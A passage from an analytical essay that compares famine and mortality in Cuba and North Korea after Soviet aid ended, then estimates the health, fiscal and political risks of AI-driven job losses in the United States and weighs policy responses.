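The order of this ranking means little, because it doesn't account for how many times each factor was tested. A factor with an even chance of appearing significant in any test would score two out of two a quarter of the time, but would reach 16 out of 19 only about once in 450 tries. Economic performance therefore has much stronger support than religious composition, although it ranks lower. Many of the studies also used the same countries and years, so their results are less independent than this calculation assumes.

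The scores also don't measure the size of an effect, and some combine conflicting results about its direction. Five of the eight results on democracy linked it to lower mortality, two linked it to higher mortality, and one was mixed. One study found that countries with a longer record of democracy had higher life expectancy after 1987, while current democracy was associated with lower life expectancy. This may be because countries were becoming democratic just as their economies collapsed.

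The count of four studies out of five overstates the evidence that privatisation was harmful. Gerry's study was the only one counted against that finding, because Earle and Gehlbach's reanalysis was not among the five. King had co-written some of the research that found privatisation harmful. Alcohol's low ranking is no more reliable, because comparing litres of pure alcohol across countries treats wine and vodka alike. Scheiring and colleagues also acknowledge that studies within countries clearly show that alcohol directly causes death.

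The results on welfare and unemployment support the idea that people are safer when their living does not depend entirely on a job. The review cites an estimate that an extra $100 of social welfare spending was associated with 1.19% lower mortality, about seven times the reduction associated with an extra $100 of national income. Inequality, which is not one of the seven features, was significant in all four tests. It may partly reflect the same thing, because benefits and minimum wages reduce inequality. The review provides little evidence about armed men or contested rule, since war was significant in only two of the four tests and its effect had no consistent direction.

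### Cuba and North Korea after Soviet aid

A list drawn from known disasters will fit those disasters, so it needs testing on other cases. Cuba and North Korea relied on cheap Soviet oil and other subsidised trade, which they lost around 1991. Both were one-party states with centrally planned economies, and both had stopped paying their foreign debts in the 1980s, but only North Korea had a famine.

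| | Cuba | North Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in national output | 37% (1991–93) | 38% (1990–98) |
| Fall in food | Energy intake per person down 36% at worst | Farm output down 30% (1992–97) |
| Life expectancy before the crisis | 74.2 (average for 1980–90) | Men 68.1, women 75.7 (1993) |
| Life expectancy during the crisis | 74.8 (average for 1991–95) | Men 60.9, women 67.3 (1997–98) |

The output figures come from *Similar Policies, Different Outcomes* (León-Manríquez, 2011). The North Korean figures are rough outside estimates, because the country's economy has been a "statistical black hole for decades" (OECD working paper *North Korea*). If they are approximately right, Cuba's economy shrank about as much as North Korea's in less than half the time, which is further evidence that speed is not the main danger.

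Based on what could have been known in 1990, the two countries had the same rating on five of the seven features. The loss of Soviet trade left an institutional gap in both, and neither population could remove its rulers. Both armies were loyal, nobody was openly contesting who should rule, and there was no sign of a surge in alcohol, drugs or weapons.

Cuba and North Korea differed in how people got food and health care. Every Cuban household had a ration book for basic foods, whether or not anyone in it had a job. Health care was free, and in 1989 family doctors and nurses checked the health of 76% of the population yearly. North Korea based rations on occupation and favoured party officials, soldiers and police, according to Human Rights Watch. Its ration system was also failing before the crisis. An office worker's daily ration had fallen from 700 grams in the 1960s to 547 grams in 1987.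 North Korea therefore rates worse than Cuba on dependence on a job and on state capacity.

### How many North Koreans died

*The North Korean Famine and Its Demographic Impact* (Goodkind and West, 2001) reports that early guesses at the famine's death toll ranged from about 200,000 to more than 3 million. *Famine in North Korea* (Haggard and Noland, 2007) narrowed this to between 600,000 and one million, or 3 to 5% of the population.

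A 2008 census made lower estimates possible. Spoorenberg and Schwekendiek (2012), in *Demographic Changes in North Korea (1993-2008)*, projected the population forward from the 1993 census and looked for death rates that would produce the population counted in 2008. They then ran the projection again without the famine and got 240,000 to 420,000 fewer deaths. They also estimated that worsening living conditions from 1993 to 2008 caused 600,000 to 850,000 excess deaths, so much of the harm came outside the famine years.

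Their famine estimate assumes that life expectancy had returned to its 1993 level by 2000. Jeon, Kim and Park (2015), in *A Study on the Population Structure of Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, object that life expectancy would then have had to fall by three years between 2000 and 2008, when child malnutrition was declining. They projected the population forward from one census and backward from the other, and adjusted the death rates until the two projections met in 1998. This gave about 490,000 famine deaths if mortality would otherwise have stayed at its 1993 level, and 574,000 if it would have slowly fallen.

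Jeon and colleagues' assumption about the recovery is more plausible, and Goodkind's revised estimate of 500,000 to 600,000 is similar to theirs. Both estimates depend on censuses and life expectancies published by the North Korean government. Jeon and colleagues estimate that children under ten and people over 60 made up about two thirds of the deaths, whereas in Russia the crisis hit working-age men hardest. They had few data on deaths by age and filled the gaps with standard mortality tables, so the age pattern for North Korea is partly an assumption.

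### How far Cuba's figures can be trusted

Franco, Bilal and colleagues (2013), in *Population-wide weight loss and regain in relation to diabetes burden*, found that Cuba's age-adjusted death rate fell slightly from 1980 to 1996 and faster after that. They treat the country's death records as essentially complete. But they fitted a single trend to the years from 1980 to 1996, which could hide a short rise in the worst years. An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, *Impact of energy intake, physical activity, and population-wide weight loss* (2007), reported modestly higher death rates among old people. Food shortages also contributed to an outbreak of nerve disease in 1993. Tens of thousands of Cubans left by sea in 1994, and an unknown number drowned.

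Cuba's infant mortality figures are the most suspect. Dunning (2001), in *Structural Reform and Medical Commerce*, calls it a seeming paradox that many health indicators improved while medicine imports fell sharply. Morris, in *Unexpected Cuba*, reports that official infant mortality fell from 11 per thousand births in 1990 to 6 in 2000. But Gonzalez and Gilleskie note that Cuba reports nearly six times as many deaths late in pregnancy as in the first days after birth, which suggests that it records some infant deaths as stillbirths.

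Even with that undercount, a famine on the scale of North Korea's would be very hard to hide. If Cuba had missed ten infant deaths per thousand births, its true life expectancy would have been about nine months lower than reported, whereas North Korea's fell by seven or eight years. Cuba may still have had some excess deaths.

### Where the list works and where it fails

The list correctly suggests that neither Cuba nor North Korea would have a civil war and that North Koreans were in more danger of starving than Cubans. The evidence on rationing also fits. Surveys in the Cuban city of Cienfuegos found that people lost an average of 5.5 kilograms between 1991 and 1995, with thin and heavy people alike losing weight, as one would expect if the shortage was widely shared. In North Korea, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Famine in North Korea*, the government protected the capital but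 cut some provinces off from state grain and later denied them aid.

But the list would also have given a false alarm for Cuba. Its government controlled most of the food and nobody could vote it out, as in China in 1959. After an unusually large street protest in Havana in August 1994, the government allowed farmers' markets to reopen that autumn. Fear of unrest may have given Cuba's rulers a reason to act even without elections, and the list does not include that factor. North Korea's government moved much more slowly. Haggard and Noland argue that it could have avoided the famine by continuing to buy food abroad or by seeking aid aggressively, since food was running short years before the 1995 floods it blamed.

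The list also leaves out how well fed people were at the start. Cubans averaged about 2,900 calories a day before the crisis, so they could lose about a third and still have some 1,860. North Koreans' rations had already been shrinking for two decades. A reader's response to Franco and colleagues in the BMJ suggests that Cuba's warm climate saved hundreds of thousands of lives. Nobody has tested this, but people need more food and fuel in a North Korean winter.

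León-Manríquez attributes Cuba's faster recovery to its steadier pursuit of foreign currency, especially from tourism. North Korea set up a special economic zone in a remote corner of the country in 1991, but it attracted only $80 million in ten years, against a target of $4.7 billion. Foreign investment in Cuba was still only $5 million in 1995, though, so the pursuit of foreign currency explains the later recovery better than it explains why Cubans survived 1993.

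Borowy (2011) reports in *Similar but different* that Cuba and Russia had similar economic crises, but deaths rose substantially only in Russia. This fits the list, because Cubans kept their rations and clinics and had no surge in cheap vodka. However, such protection helps only while the state can supply it. Cuba's infant mortality rose from 4.0 to 9.9 per thousand births between 2018 and 2025, according to Main, Sammut and colleagues (2026), in *US Sanctions and the Sharp Rise in Infant Mortality in Cuba*. The country still had a ration book and free health care during those years.

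### Too few cases for seven features

Seven features could combine in 128 ways even if each were simply present or absent, but the main table has only nine cases, so many other lists of features would fit the outcomes equally well. The features also tend to occur together. Punjab, the Congo and Iraq all had an institutional gap, a weak state, unreliable armed men and contested rule, so it is impossible to tell from those three cases alone which of the four mattered most.

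Hindsight also affects the ratings. A government that let two million people die looks weak or indifferent to anyone who knows the toll, so a rater may mark those features as present because of the deaths they are supposed to explain. A fairer test would have people rate a random sample of transitions without knowing how many had died.

Such a sample would include many places that had several of the features but where little happened, such as some of the African countries that became independent in 1960. The features raise the risk of mass death, but we cannot tell by how much from nine chosen cases.

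## Jobs, income and health in an AI-driven shift

Russia's economy was shrinking when its death rate rose sharply, but an AI-driven shift should make economies grow. Firms replace workers with AI mainly when it lets them produce as much for less money, so a country that automates millions of jobs should have more to share out and more profit to tax. That is the best economic reason to expect fewer deaths than in Russia. However, growth does not help people who have no claim on what the economy produces. In Bengal, for example, labourers starved near well-stocked shops because their pay no longer bought enough rice.

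Some American white-collar industries are already producing more with fewer workers. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) describes a group of these industries that produces more than 40% of national output with 20% of the workforce. They added an average of 569,000 jobs a year from 2010 to 2019, but their employment peaked in November 2022 and had fallen by 1.9% by the time of the article.

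Wages can lag behind output for a long time. In *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, the economist Betsey Stevenson notes that output per head in Britain rose between 1760 and 1840 while real wages hardly did. Life expectancy in England and Wales broadly stagnated until the 1870s, but much of the reason was crowded, dirty towns, which AI would not bring back.

Bengal is not a close match for a rich country either. Rice became unaffordable there because other buyers had more to spend on it, but people who grow rich from AI will not eat much more. Housing and medical care are more likely to become unaffordable, since their supply grows slowly. An American who loses a wage is more likely to go without medicine or a home than to starve.

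### Missing jobs, and few layoffs

By late 2026 AI seemed to be affecting hiring in the United States much more than layoffs. Unemployment was 4.0% in November. Early that month, the four-week average of new weekly claims for unemployment benefits was 195,000, the lowest on record, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off about 1.6 million people in an ordinary month. The count leaves out firms that stopped hiring instead of laying people off, and it may include cuts that firms wanted to make anyway and blamed on AI. Goldman's model estimated a net loss of about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June.

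*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the group RAISE US. The researchers found that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued on its 2005 to 2019 trend. About 700,000 of these jobs had existed in April 2023, and the rest were never created. The researchers wrote that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place." In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings for beginners was 3 to 8% below its recent average. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

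The number of missing jobs, like the number of excess deaths, depends on the baseline. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the institute's chief economist, instead extended the growth rate of 2015 to 2019 and got a total twice as large. The two estimates also seem to cover slightly different groups of jobs.

AEI's *The AI Jobs Bloodbath That Keeps Getting Postponed* reports that employment has fallen modestly since late 2022 among 20- to 24-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, but not among older workers in those occupations. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* notes that such declines began immediately after ChatGPT came out. Few firms could have reorganised their work around it so quickly, so AI is a less convincing explanation for the early part of the fall.

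Many firms have hardly started using AI. In the Census Bureau's latest survey, a quarter of American establishments reported using it, compared with more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Adoption was 2.3 percentage points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier.

The unemployment rate leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, so a low rate is only partly reassuring. The American labour force shrank by a million in a year, and hourly pay rose by 3.0% while prices rose 3.7%, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. Retirement and lower immigration could explain much of the fall in the labour force.

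None of this evidence measures deaths. TechEquity's *AI & Jobs* reviewed 28 of the most widely cited publications. Thirteen concluded that AI was displacing many workers or would, thirteen that its effect on employment was unclear, and two that new jobs would make up for those lost. A study of deaths would probably find little so far. Laid-off men in Pennsylvania had about 1.5 more deaths per thousand a year than other men. At that rate, 208,000 layoffs would cause about 300 extra deaths a year, too few to detect among the roughly three million American deaths each year.

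### How fast the jobs might go

Forecasts of when AI could do most paid work differ by more than a decade. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded in November 2026, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance that AI would surpass every human expert before 2029 at more than 50%, and the researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20% (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel, 2026). Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Patel expects superintelligence by 2030.

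Even very capable AI might replace workers slowly. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the computer scientist Narayanan (2026) argued that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and that people will spend more of their time checking and supervising what AI produces. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output, such as loyalty or having someone to share the blame. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in May 2025 that unemployment could reach 10 to 20% within one to five years. Unemployment had not risen toward that level by November 2026, but most of the forecast period remained.

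Goldman's economists expect AI to eventually raise productivity by 15% and displace up to 9% of workers, with job losses coming in bursts, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*. In the past, firms automated routine work mostly during recessions. The share of Americans in jobs such as clerk or machine operator fell in the downturns of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and never recovered. In 25 occupations that earlier technologies had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose.

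This pattern could make a slow change feel sudden. Goldman has estimated that about 15 million workers would be displaced over a decade. Spread evenly, that is 125,000 a month, less than a tenth of ordinary layoffs. If half of them lost their jobs in a single recession, that would add 7.5 million job losses to the recession's usual ones. The added losses alone would be not far below the 8.7 million jobs the United States lost in the whole Great Recession.

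In the historical cases, rapid change was most dangerous when old institutions, such as pension offices and currencies, ended before new ones were ready. AI does not abolish those institutions, but many Americans get their income and medical care through their jobs. The danger therefore depends on whether jobs disappear faster than governments can provide income and care in another way.

### Dependence on a job

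Roughly half of Americans get health insurance through their own or a relative's employer. A laid-off worker can usually keep the plan for 18 months but must pay the whole premium, which averaged about $27,000 for a family in 2025. Medicaid covers most adults with very low incomes in 40 states. In most of the others, adults without children can't get it however poor they are. A 2025 law requires most adults who qualify through the programme's expansion to prove, from January 2027, that they work, study or volunteer for 80 hours a month. States can seek exemptions for areas with very high unemployment, but elsewhere people who lose their jobs to AI could also lose Medicaid.

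US unemployment insurance lasts at most 26 weeks in most states and about 12 in a few, and it usually replaces less than half of a worker's pay. Hungary, a far poorer country, offered more generous benefits in the early 1990s. US benefits also require recent earnings, so a graduate who has never found a job gets nothing. If the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US are right, many of the people AI has affected so far are graduates in this position.

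Extra weeks of unemployment benefits become available when a state's unemployment rate is high. This works in an ordinary recession, when laid-off people keep looking for work. If they stop looking, the unemployment rate can fall even as more people are out of work, and the extra weeks may never start.

Goldman found that displaced workers aged 35 and over were suffering the largest losses and that finding a new job took about five weeks longer, according to *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Similarly, when telephone exchanges became automatic, the women already working as operators suffered, although later generations found other work, as The Argument recounts.

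Most rich democracies provide health care whether or not a person has a job, and many replace more of a lost wage than the United States does. An AI-driven shift should therefore cause fewer deaths there than in the United States. It would still cause some, since men who lost their jobs in Denmark and the Netherlands also died at higher rates.

### Whether governments could pay

Russia's government could not collect enough tax in the 1990s to support the unemployed. A rich country that automates successfully should be able to. American output is about $33 trillion a year, so a 15% gain would add about $5 trillion. Paying 15 million displaced workers $50,000 each would cost $750 billion, or 15% of the gain. The federal government collects about 17% of national output, so it could raise roughly $750 billion from the gain without new taxes, provided the new income was taxed as heavily as the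 old.

Replacing workers with AI would probably reduce federal tax revenue, because the American tax system relies heavily on wages. Payroll taxes supply about a third of federal revenue, and individual income tax, most of which comes from wages, supplies about half. In a simplified example, an unmarried worker earning $80,000 pays nearly $9,000 in income tax, and the worker and employer together pay about $12,000 in payroll taxes, for a total of about $21,000. If the employer replaces the worker with an AI service that costs $20,000 a year, its profit rises by about $66,000, and it pays about $14,000 in corporate tax on that profit at the 21% rate. If the AI company's entire $20,000 is also taxable profit, the total tax is about $18,000, roughly $3,000 less than before.

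The government has lost between $3,000 and $7,000 in revenue and may also have to support the worker. Shareholders may pay some tax on the profit later, but pension funds and many foreign owners don't. Congress could close this gap by taxing profits or the use of AI more heavily, so the shortage would result from tax law. The timing would be harder to fix, because if most displacement happens in recessions, the cost of supporting workers will rise just as revenue falls.

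Countries that sell office services abroad could be in a much worse position. Call centres and similar businesses in the Philippines employed about 1.8 million people in 2024 and earned some $38 billion, or 8% of the country's output. If American firms replaced them with AI, the United States would gain at the expense of the Philippines, which could not tax the companies that benefited. Unemployment benefit in the Philippines pays half of a worker's insured wage for at most two months. Output and government revenue in such a country could fall, as they did in Russia, even while the world economy grew.

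### Help that starts before the jobs go

The timing of support matters because mortality among displaced men in Pennsylvania rose most in the first few years after a layoff. A programme that took three years to create would miss those years. Several American proposals differ in how soon support would begin.

Citizens Union's *AI Is Moving Fast* describes an "AI Dividend" that would begin automatically under set economic conditions, such as a sustained fall in the share of people working or looking for work. It would fund training and direct payments to Americans. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* favours wage insurance, which would temporarily replace part of the lost income of older workers who take lower-paid jobs. Congressman Greg Casar wants to tax AI to pay for a mass employment programme, and his *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026) compares the threat to the Great Depression. Gene Sperling,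 who advised three Democratic presidents, would also create jobs, mainly in care, education and public services.

| Support | Who would get it | When it would start | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing unemployment insurance | Laid-off workers with recent earnings | Within weeks | Short, and excludes people never hired |
| AI Dividend | Americans generally | Automatically, once conditions are met | The conditions may be met too late |
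| Wage insurance | Older workers in lower-paid new jobs | On finding a job | Nothing for people who find no job |
| Public employment | People without work | Once agencies have created the posts | Slow to build |

Only the existing insurance is ready to pay. Of the new ideas, the AI Dividend could respond fastest, but only if Congress passed it beforehand and chose the right conditions for triggering payments. The conditions described would be hard to set. The labour force was already shrinking in 2026, possibly for reasons unrelated to AI, so a sensitive trigger might have paid out by mistake. If the trigger were strict, it could miss a problem that mainly affects young people.

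Wage insurance addresses lower pay, the best-supported explanation for the long-run rise in mortality among displaced men. But the payments would be temporary, while those men's pay losses lasted more than a decade. The payments would also go to workers of the wrong ages if the Pennsylvania results still hold, because the long-run harm was mainly to men displaced before 60.

Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Sperling objects to equal cash payments for everyone because they leave out the purpose and social ties that people get from work. The mortality evidence is compatible with this but doesn't prove it. If lost pay explains only part of the long-run effect on mortality, loneliness or loss of purpose could explain some of the rest. Cash would still prevent deaths that happen because people can't afford rent or medicine, and people who are too ill to work couldn't take public jobs.

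Governments can also act quickly without a plan. In March 2020, within two weeks of the declaration of a national emergency over COVID-19, Congress added $600 a week to unemployment benefits and extended them to the self-employed. Old state computer systems delayed many people's payments by weeks or months, and the supplement expired at the end of July, while unemployment was above 10%. A slow decline in hiring would put less pressure on Congress than the pandemic did, because the pandemic was an obvious emergency that affected everyone at once.

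People who disagree about how many jobs AI will take can still agree on preparing. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) sets out three views of the future of work and argues that the case for acting now does not depend on knowing which is right. In Platformer's *An economist's case against the AI jobs-pocalypse*, the labour economist Kathryn Anne Edwards doubts that AI will leave a class of people permanently idle, but still wants the government to repair the safety net. Health insurance that does not depend on a job would help people in any recession.

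### Alcohol and drugs

Vodka became very cheap in Russia just as people lost secure work, and this was one of the conditions that made the crisis so deadly. Rich countries lack that condition. AI does not require governments to give up their controls on alcohol, and automation would not make alcohol much cheaper where taxes are a large part of the price.

Illegal drugs are a greater danger, especially in the United States. About 80,000 Americans died of overdoses in 2024, even though deaths had fallen sharply, and illegally made fentanyl remained cheap and widely available. If job loss and drug supply multiply each other's effects, the same AI-driven job losses could kill more people in Ohio than in Italy or Japan, where far fewer people use such drugs.

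### Ten million displaced workers

Two rough calculations show how much the effects of an AI-driven shift depend on which past case it resembles. The first applies the Pennsylvania death rates to ten million American workers. *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar central estimate of about 11 million people in declining occupations who will need new jobs within a decade, with a range of 6 to 16 million.

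The calculation assumes that all ten million lose long-held jobs at once and would otherwise die at a rate of 3.7 per thousand a year, like the men in Pennsylvania who kept their jobs. It also assumes that the sharp early rise in mortality lasts three years.

extra deaths a year = 10,000,000 × 0.0037 × increase in death rate

| Time since job loss | Increase in death rate | Extra deaths a year | Extra deaths in the period |
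|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 years | 50 to 100% | 18,500 to 37,000 | 55,500 to 111,000 |
| Next 17 years | 10 to 15% | 3,700 to 5,550 | 63,000 to 94,000 |
| All 20 years | | | About 120,000 to 205,000 |

In the worst years, the toll would be about 1% of all American deaths and less than half the number of overdose deaths in 2024. The later figures are probably too low for workers like those in Pennsylvania, because the normal death rate rises as people age. They may be too high for a workforce that includes women and younger people. Many of the 11 million would also change jobs without being laid off. Nobody has measured how never being hired affects a young person's risk of death.

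The calculation also covers only the workers themselves. Estimates for whole areas include relatives and neighbours, but they differ on whether deaths would rise. Ten million jobs is equivalent to about 3.6% of Americans aged 16 and over. In the Great Recession, a loss of that size relative to population in jobs outside manufacturing was associated with about 4% fewer deaths, or some 120,000 a year. An equal loss of factory jobs was associated with about 5% more deaths, or over 150,000 a year.

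The fall in deaths is unlikely to recur, because it seems to have come largely from cleaner air as industry and traffic slowed, and an AI boom would not slow them. Office jobs differ from factory jobs, but many also pay better and are more secure than the jobs their holders could find afterwards, which is probably what made factory jobs so hard to lose. The increase in deaths is therefore the more plausible guide to the direction of the effect, though not to its size.

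### A crisis on the Russian scale

The second calculation assumes that US deaths would rise by the same percentage as deaths in Russia did. Russia recorded about 1.66 million deaths in 1990 and 2.30 million in 1994, an increase of nearly 40%. About 3.1 million Americans die each year, so the same percentage increase would mean about 1.2 million more deaths a year at the peak.

Even a repeat of the Russian crisis would probably kill fewer Americans than that. Death rates in Russia rose most steeply among people of working age, who account for a smaller share of deaths in the United States than in Russia. About 700,000 Americans aged 25 to 64 die each year. If their death rate rose by 68%, as it did among Russian men aged 20 to 64, about 480,000 more of them would die each year, plus a smaller increase among older people. The 480,000 figure is an overestimate in one respect, because Russian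 women's death rates rose much less than men's.

Both calculations apply a death rate from one event to another without estimating how likely the second event is, so neither is a forecast. The Pennsylvania figures come from men in a severe industrial recession more than forty years ago. The Russian figures come from a period when output and state services collapsed and cheap vodka became widely available. Researchers still cannot fully explain the rise in Russian deaths, so they cannot say which parts of it would recur. In late 2026 the United States had few AI layoffs, and its government could still collect taxes and pay benefits, so job loss alone would be very unlikely to raise deaths to the Russian figure.

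### Medical gains

AI could also save lives by speeding up the search for drugs and helping doctors find diseases earlier. Modest gains across the population would outweigh losses on the scale seen in Pennsylvania. If each of the ten million workers was displaced at 40 and died 1 to 1.5 years early, they would lose 10 to 15 million years of life in total. That averages 11 to 16 days for each of 340 million Americans. American life expectancy rose by about seven months between 2023 and 2024, mainly because fewer people died of overdoses and COVID-19.

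A crisis like Russia's would be harder for medicine to offset. Russian men lost almost as much life expectancy in five years as East German men gained in 19 years with the help of western hospitals, drugs and pensions.

The gains and losses would also go to different people. Older people have most of the diseases that better medicine treats, while layoffs mainly harm people of working age. In East Germany, men under 65 gained nothing from living near a university hospital with modern equipment. New drugs usually take about ten years to reach patients, so people who lost their jobs in the meantime could die without benefiting from them. Americans who had lost their insurance might not be able to afford the drugs.

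National death rates could therefore fall throughout an AI-driven shift even as displaced workers died early. To detect those deaths, researchers would have to follow individual workers after they lost their jobs, as the Pennsylvania study did, and find a way to follow young people who were never hired.

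## Political order in an AI-driven shift

Workers who lose their jobs to AI will be safer if their government has both the money to support them and a reason to do so. A rich country that automates successfully should have the money. Some economists and AI researchers doubt that it would still have the reason, because governments protect people partly out of need for their work, taxes and military service. That need would shrink if AI did most of the work, generated most of the taxable profit and replaced many of the soldiers.

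### Rulers who no longer need workers

Being useful to a ruler can help people, but it does not guarantee their safety. In Bengal in 1943, the government fed the factory workers it needed for the war while rural labourers starved. Mao's government depended on peasants for both grain and labour, yet millions of them died.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how people could lose even this protection. The argument has four premises.

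1. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, elites shared wealth and power because they needed workers and feared unrest.
2. AI and robots could do the work, so elites would no longer need most people.
3. AI surveillance could suppress unrest and virtual worlds could distract people from politics, so elites would have less to fear.
4. Moral commitment would not fill the gap, because rich families could live almost entirely apart from everyone else.

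Elites would then have no reason to pay for a basic income, and could undo public education, health care and pensions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, an extreme outcome that may be unlikely. The outcome requires both the second and third premises, because elites who needed no workers but still feared riots would have a reason to share their wealth.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone wants to abandon the public. They argue that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and indirectly, because the systems need human labour and thought. Both kinds of influence would weaken as AI replaced people. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI would make that behaviour more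 effective. The damage would spread, since companies that grew rich from AI could spend money to change the law. In the end, people might be unable to influence events or even meet their basic needs.

AI could weaken a government's financial incentive to spend on its workers. In an invented example, a government spends $10,000 a year on each worker's education and health, which raises the worker's output by $40,000. At a tax rate of 30%, it gets $12,000 back. If AI does most of the work and the same spending raises output by only $10,000, the government gets back $3,000 and loses $7,000. It may still spend the money, but only if voters demand it, rulers fear the public or officials think it is right.

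*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A financial crash, a war or a public revolt could interrupt that progress. AI also needs chips and electricity, so a collapsing society might be unable to keep replacing its workers with AI.

### Governments that live on oil

Governments with large oil revenues depend less on their people's work and taxes, so they provide a partial test. *From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) begins with two countries that had long-ruling autocrats and similar resource income.

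| | Oman | Equatorial Guinea |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly resource income per person, 1995–2014 | Just over $8,000 | Just over $8,000 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 1971 | 159 | 263 |
| Child deaths per 1,000 births, 2010 | 9 | 109 |
| Regional average | 32 | 89 |

Eibl and Hertog agree with the pessimists that rulers of oil states usually keep the money for themselves, but argue that they share it when an organised mass movement threatens to overthrow the central government, as one did in Oman in the 1960s and 1970s. In a worldwide comparison, oil states that faced such a threat had secondary-school enrolment 15 percentage points higher over the following 15 years than oil states that did not. Access to health care and education also became more equal. They found no such benefit from separatist movements, or in countries without much oil.

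This supports Carvalho's first premise, because fear led rulers to look after people whose labour they hardly needed. It also makes the third premise more worrying. Repression is risky for a ruler partly because soldiers may change sides. If AI made repression more reliable, a ruler in the same position as Oman's might choose it over building clinics. However, welfare systems tend to last once they exist, because taking them away gives the opposition a cause.

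It is less clear that oil states neglect their people on average. Most studies link oil income to worse health and education, but many of them compare oil states with other countries at the same income. Oil raises income very quickly, so a poor country that has just struck oil will look bad beside an equally rich one that spent generations building schools and hospitals. Eibl and Hertog cite a few studies that avoid this problem and find that oil improves people's lives.

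The small Gulf monarchies also fit the theory badly. In Qatar and Kuwait, foreigners do most of the work but receive few public benefits, while citizens receive generous ones even though their labour matters much less to the economy. Citizenship seems to protect people there more than economic usefulness does.

Norway is the most encouraging example for rich democracies. It had free elections and a capable civil service before it found oil in 1969, and it puts its oil revenue into a public fund. But Norway still needs its people to work and pay taxes, and no democracy has yet been able to do without most of its workers.

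The amount a government shares may also matter. In *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, Cordella and Onder (2020) found that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it. Direct payments to people prevented conflict more effectively than payments to local governments. If sharing AI profits had similar effects, a small dividend could be worse than none in a country already close to conflict.

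### Voters, and people who already do not work

People can vote even if no employer needs their work. Barak (2026), in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, argues that a permanent underclass is not sustainable while the United States remains a democracy. Few politicians in either party are committed to free markets regardless of the consequences, and many voters in both parties fear AI. If AI caused hardship for most voters, the government would have to respond.

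Rich democracies also spend heavily on people who do not work. Pensions are among the largest items in most national budgets, even though pensioners pay little wage tax and do not serve in the army. Even Carvalho thinks governments cannot dismantle the welfare state, citing the likely political consequences of ending Social Security, the American public pension.

Pensioners may be a special case, because they vote in large numbers and most people expect to grow old. Working-age Americans without jobs have had much less success, as their short unemployment benefits and the new work requirements for Medicaid show. Graduates who never find work might be treated like today's unemployed rather than like pensioners.

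Both replies also assume that elections will still decide what governments do. Carvalho expects AI companies to spend heavily on lobbying and persuasion, and expects governments that have lost income tax to bargain with those companies for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country that still holds elections but whose politicians rely on AI to advise them, draft laws and carry out policy. Either could happen without a coup, so voters might not notice when they had lost control.

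### Anger in a growing economy

Hall (2026), in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, considers how voters would react if unemployment rose during a boom. In a recession the rich usually lose money too, and Hall thinks Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal was possible partly because the financial elite had suffered along with farmers and the unemployed. In an AI boom, people without work would watch others grow rich and would be furious at being left out. The closest precedent is the Industrial Revolution, when political systems took most of a century to adjust and there were several revolutions and near-revolutions.

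Hall predicts a real backlash, with demands for punitive policies, if unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public blames AI. That would mean a rise from 4.0% in November 2026 to about 6%. Recent estimates suggest that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment. At that rate, if unemployment rose by two points before the 2028 election, the Republicans could lose about two points of the vote, a loss large enough to have defeated Donald Trump in 2024.

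Hall admits that the threshold is arbitrary. The estimates come mostly from periods when unemployment rose as output fell, so they may not apply to a boom. The trigger would also miss young people who have given up looking for a first job.

The anger could spread well beyond the people who lose their jobs. Voters judge the economy partly by what happens to people like themselves, so parents whose children cannot find jobs may change their votes even if their own jobs are safe. Hall expects people to demand bans on AI in whole industries, workers' consent before firms automate, and much higher taxes.

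AI companies have proposed milder measures, including a 32-hour week and public wealth funds. Hall doubts that people would accept a settlement written by the companies responsible for the disruption, and argues that lasting social contracts come from conflict between groups with real power. If that is right, workers are likely to get the best terms while employers still need them. But Hall advises the companies to focus on measuring job losses for now, since nobody yet knows how large they will be.

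### The November 2026 elections

In May 2026, Hall saw anxiety about AI but no backlash. In a recent Fox News poll, at most 1% of Americans had named AI as the country's most important issue. Six months later, with unemployment still low, Democrats won both houses of Congress. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. This looks like the start of a backlash, and it came without the rise in unemployment that Hall expected to trigger one. However, people can oppose a data centre for its effect on their neighbourhood without objecting to AI itself.

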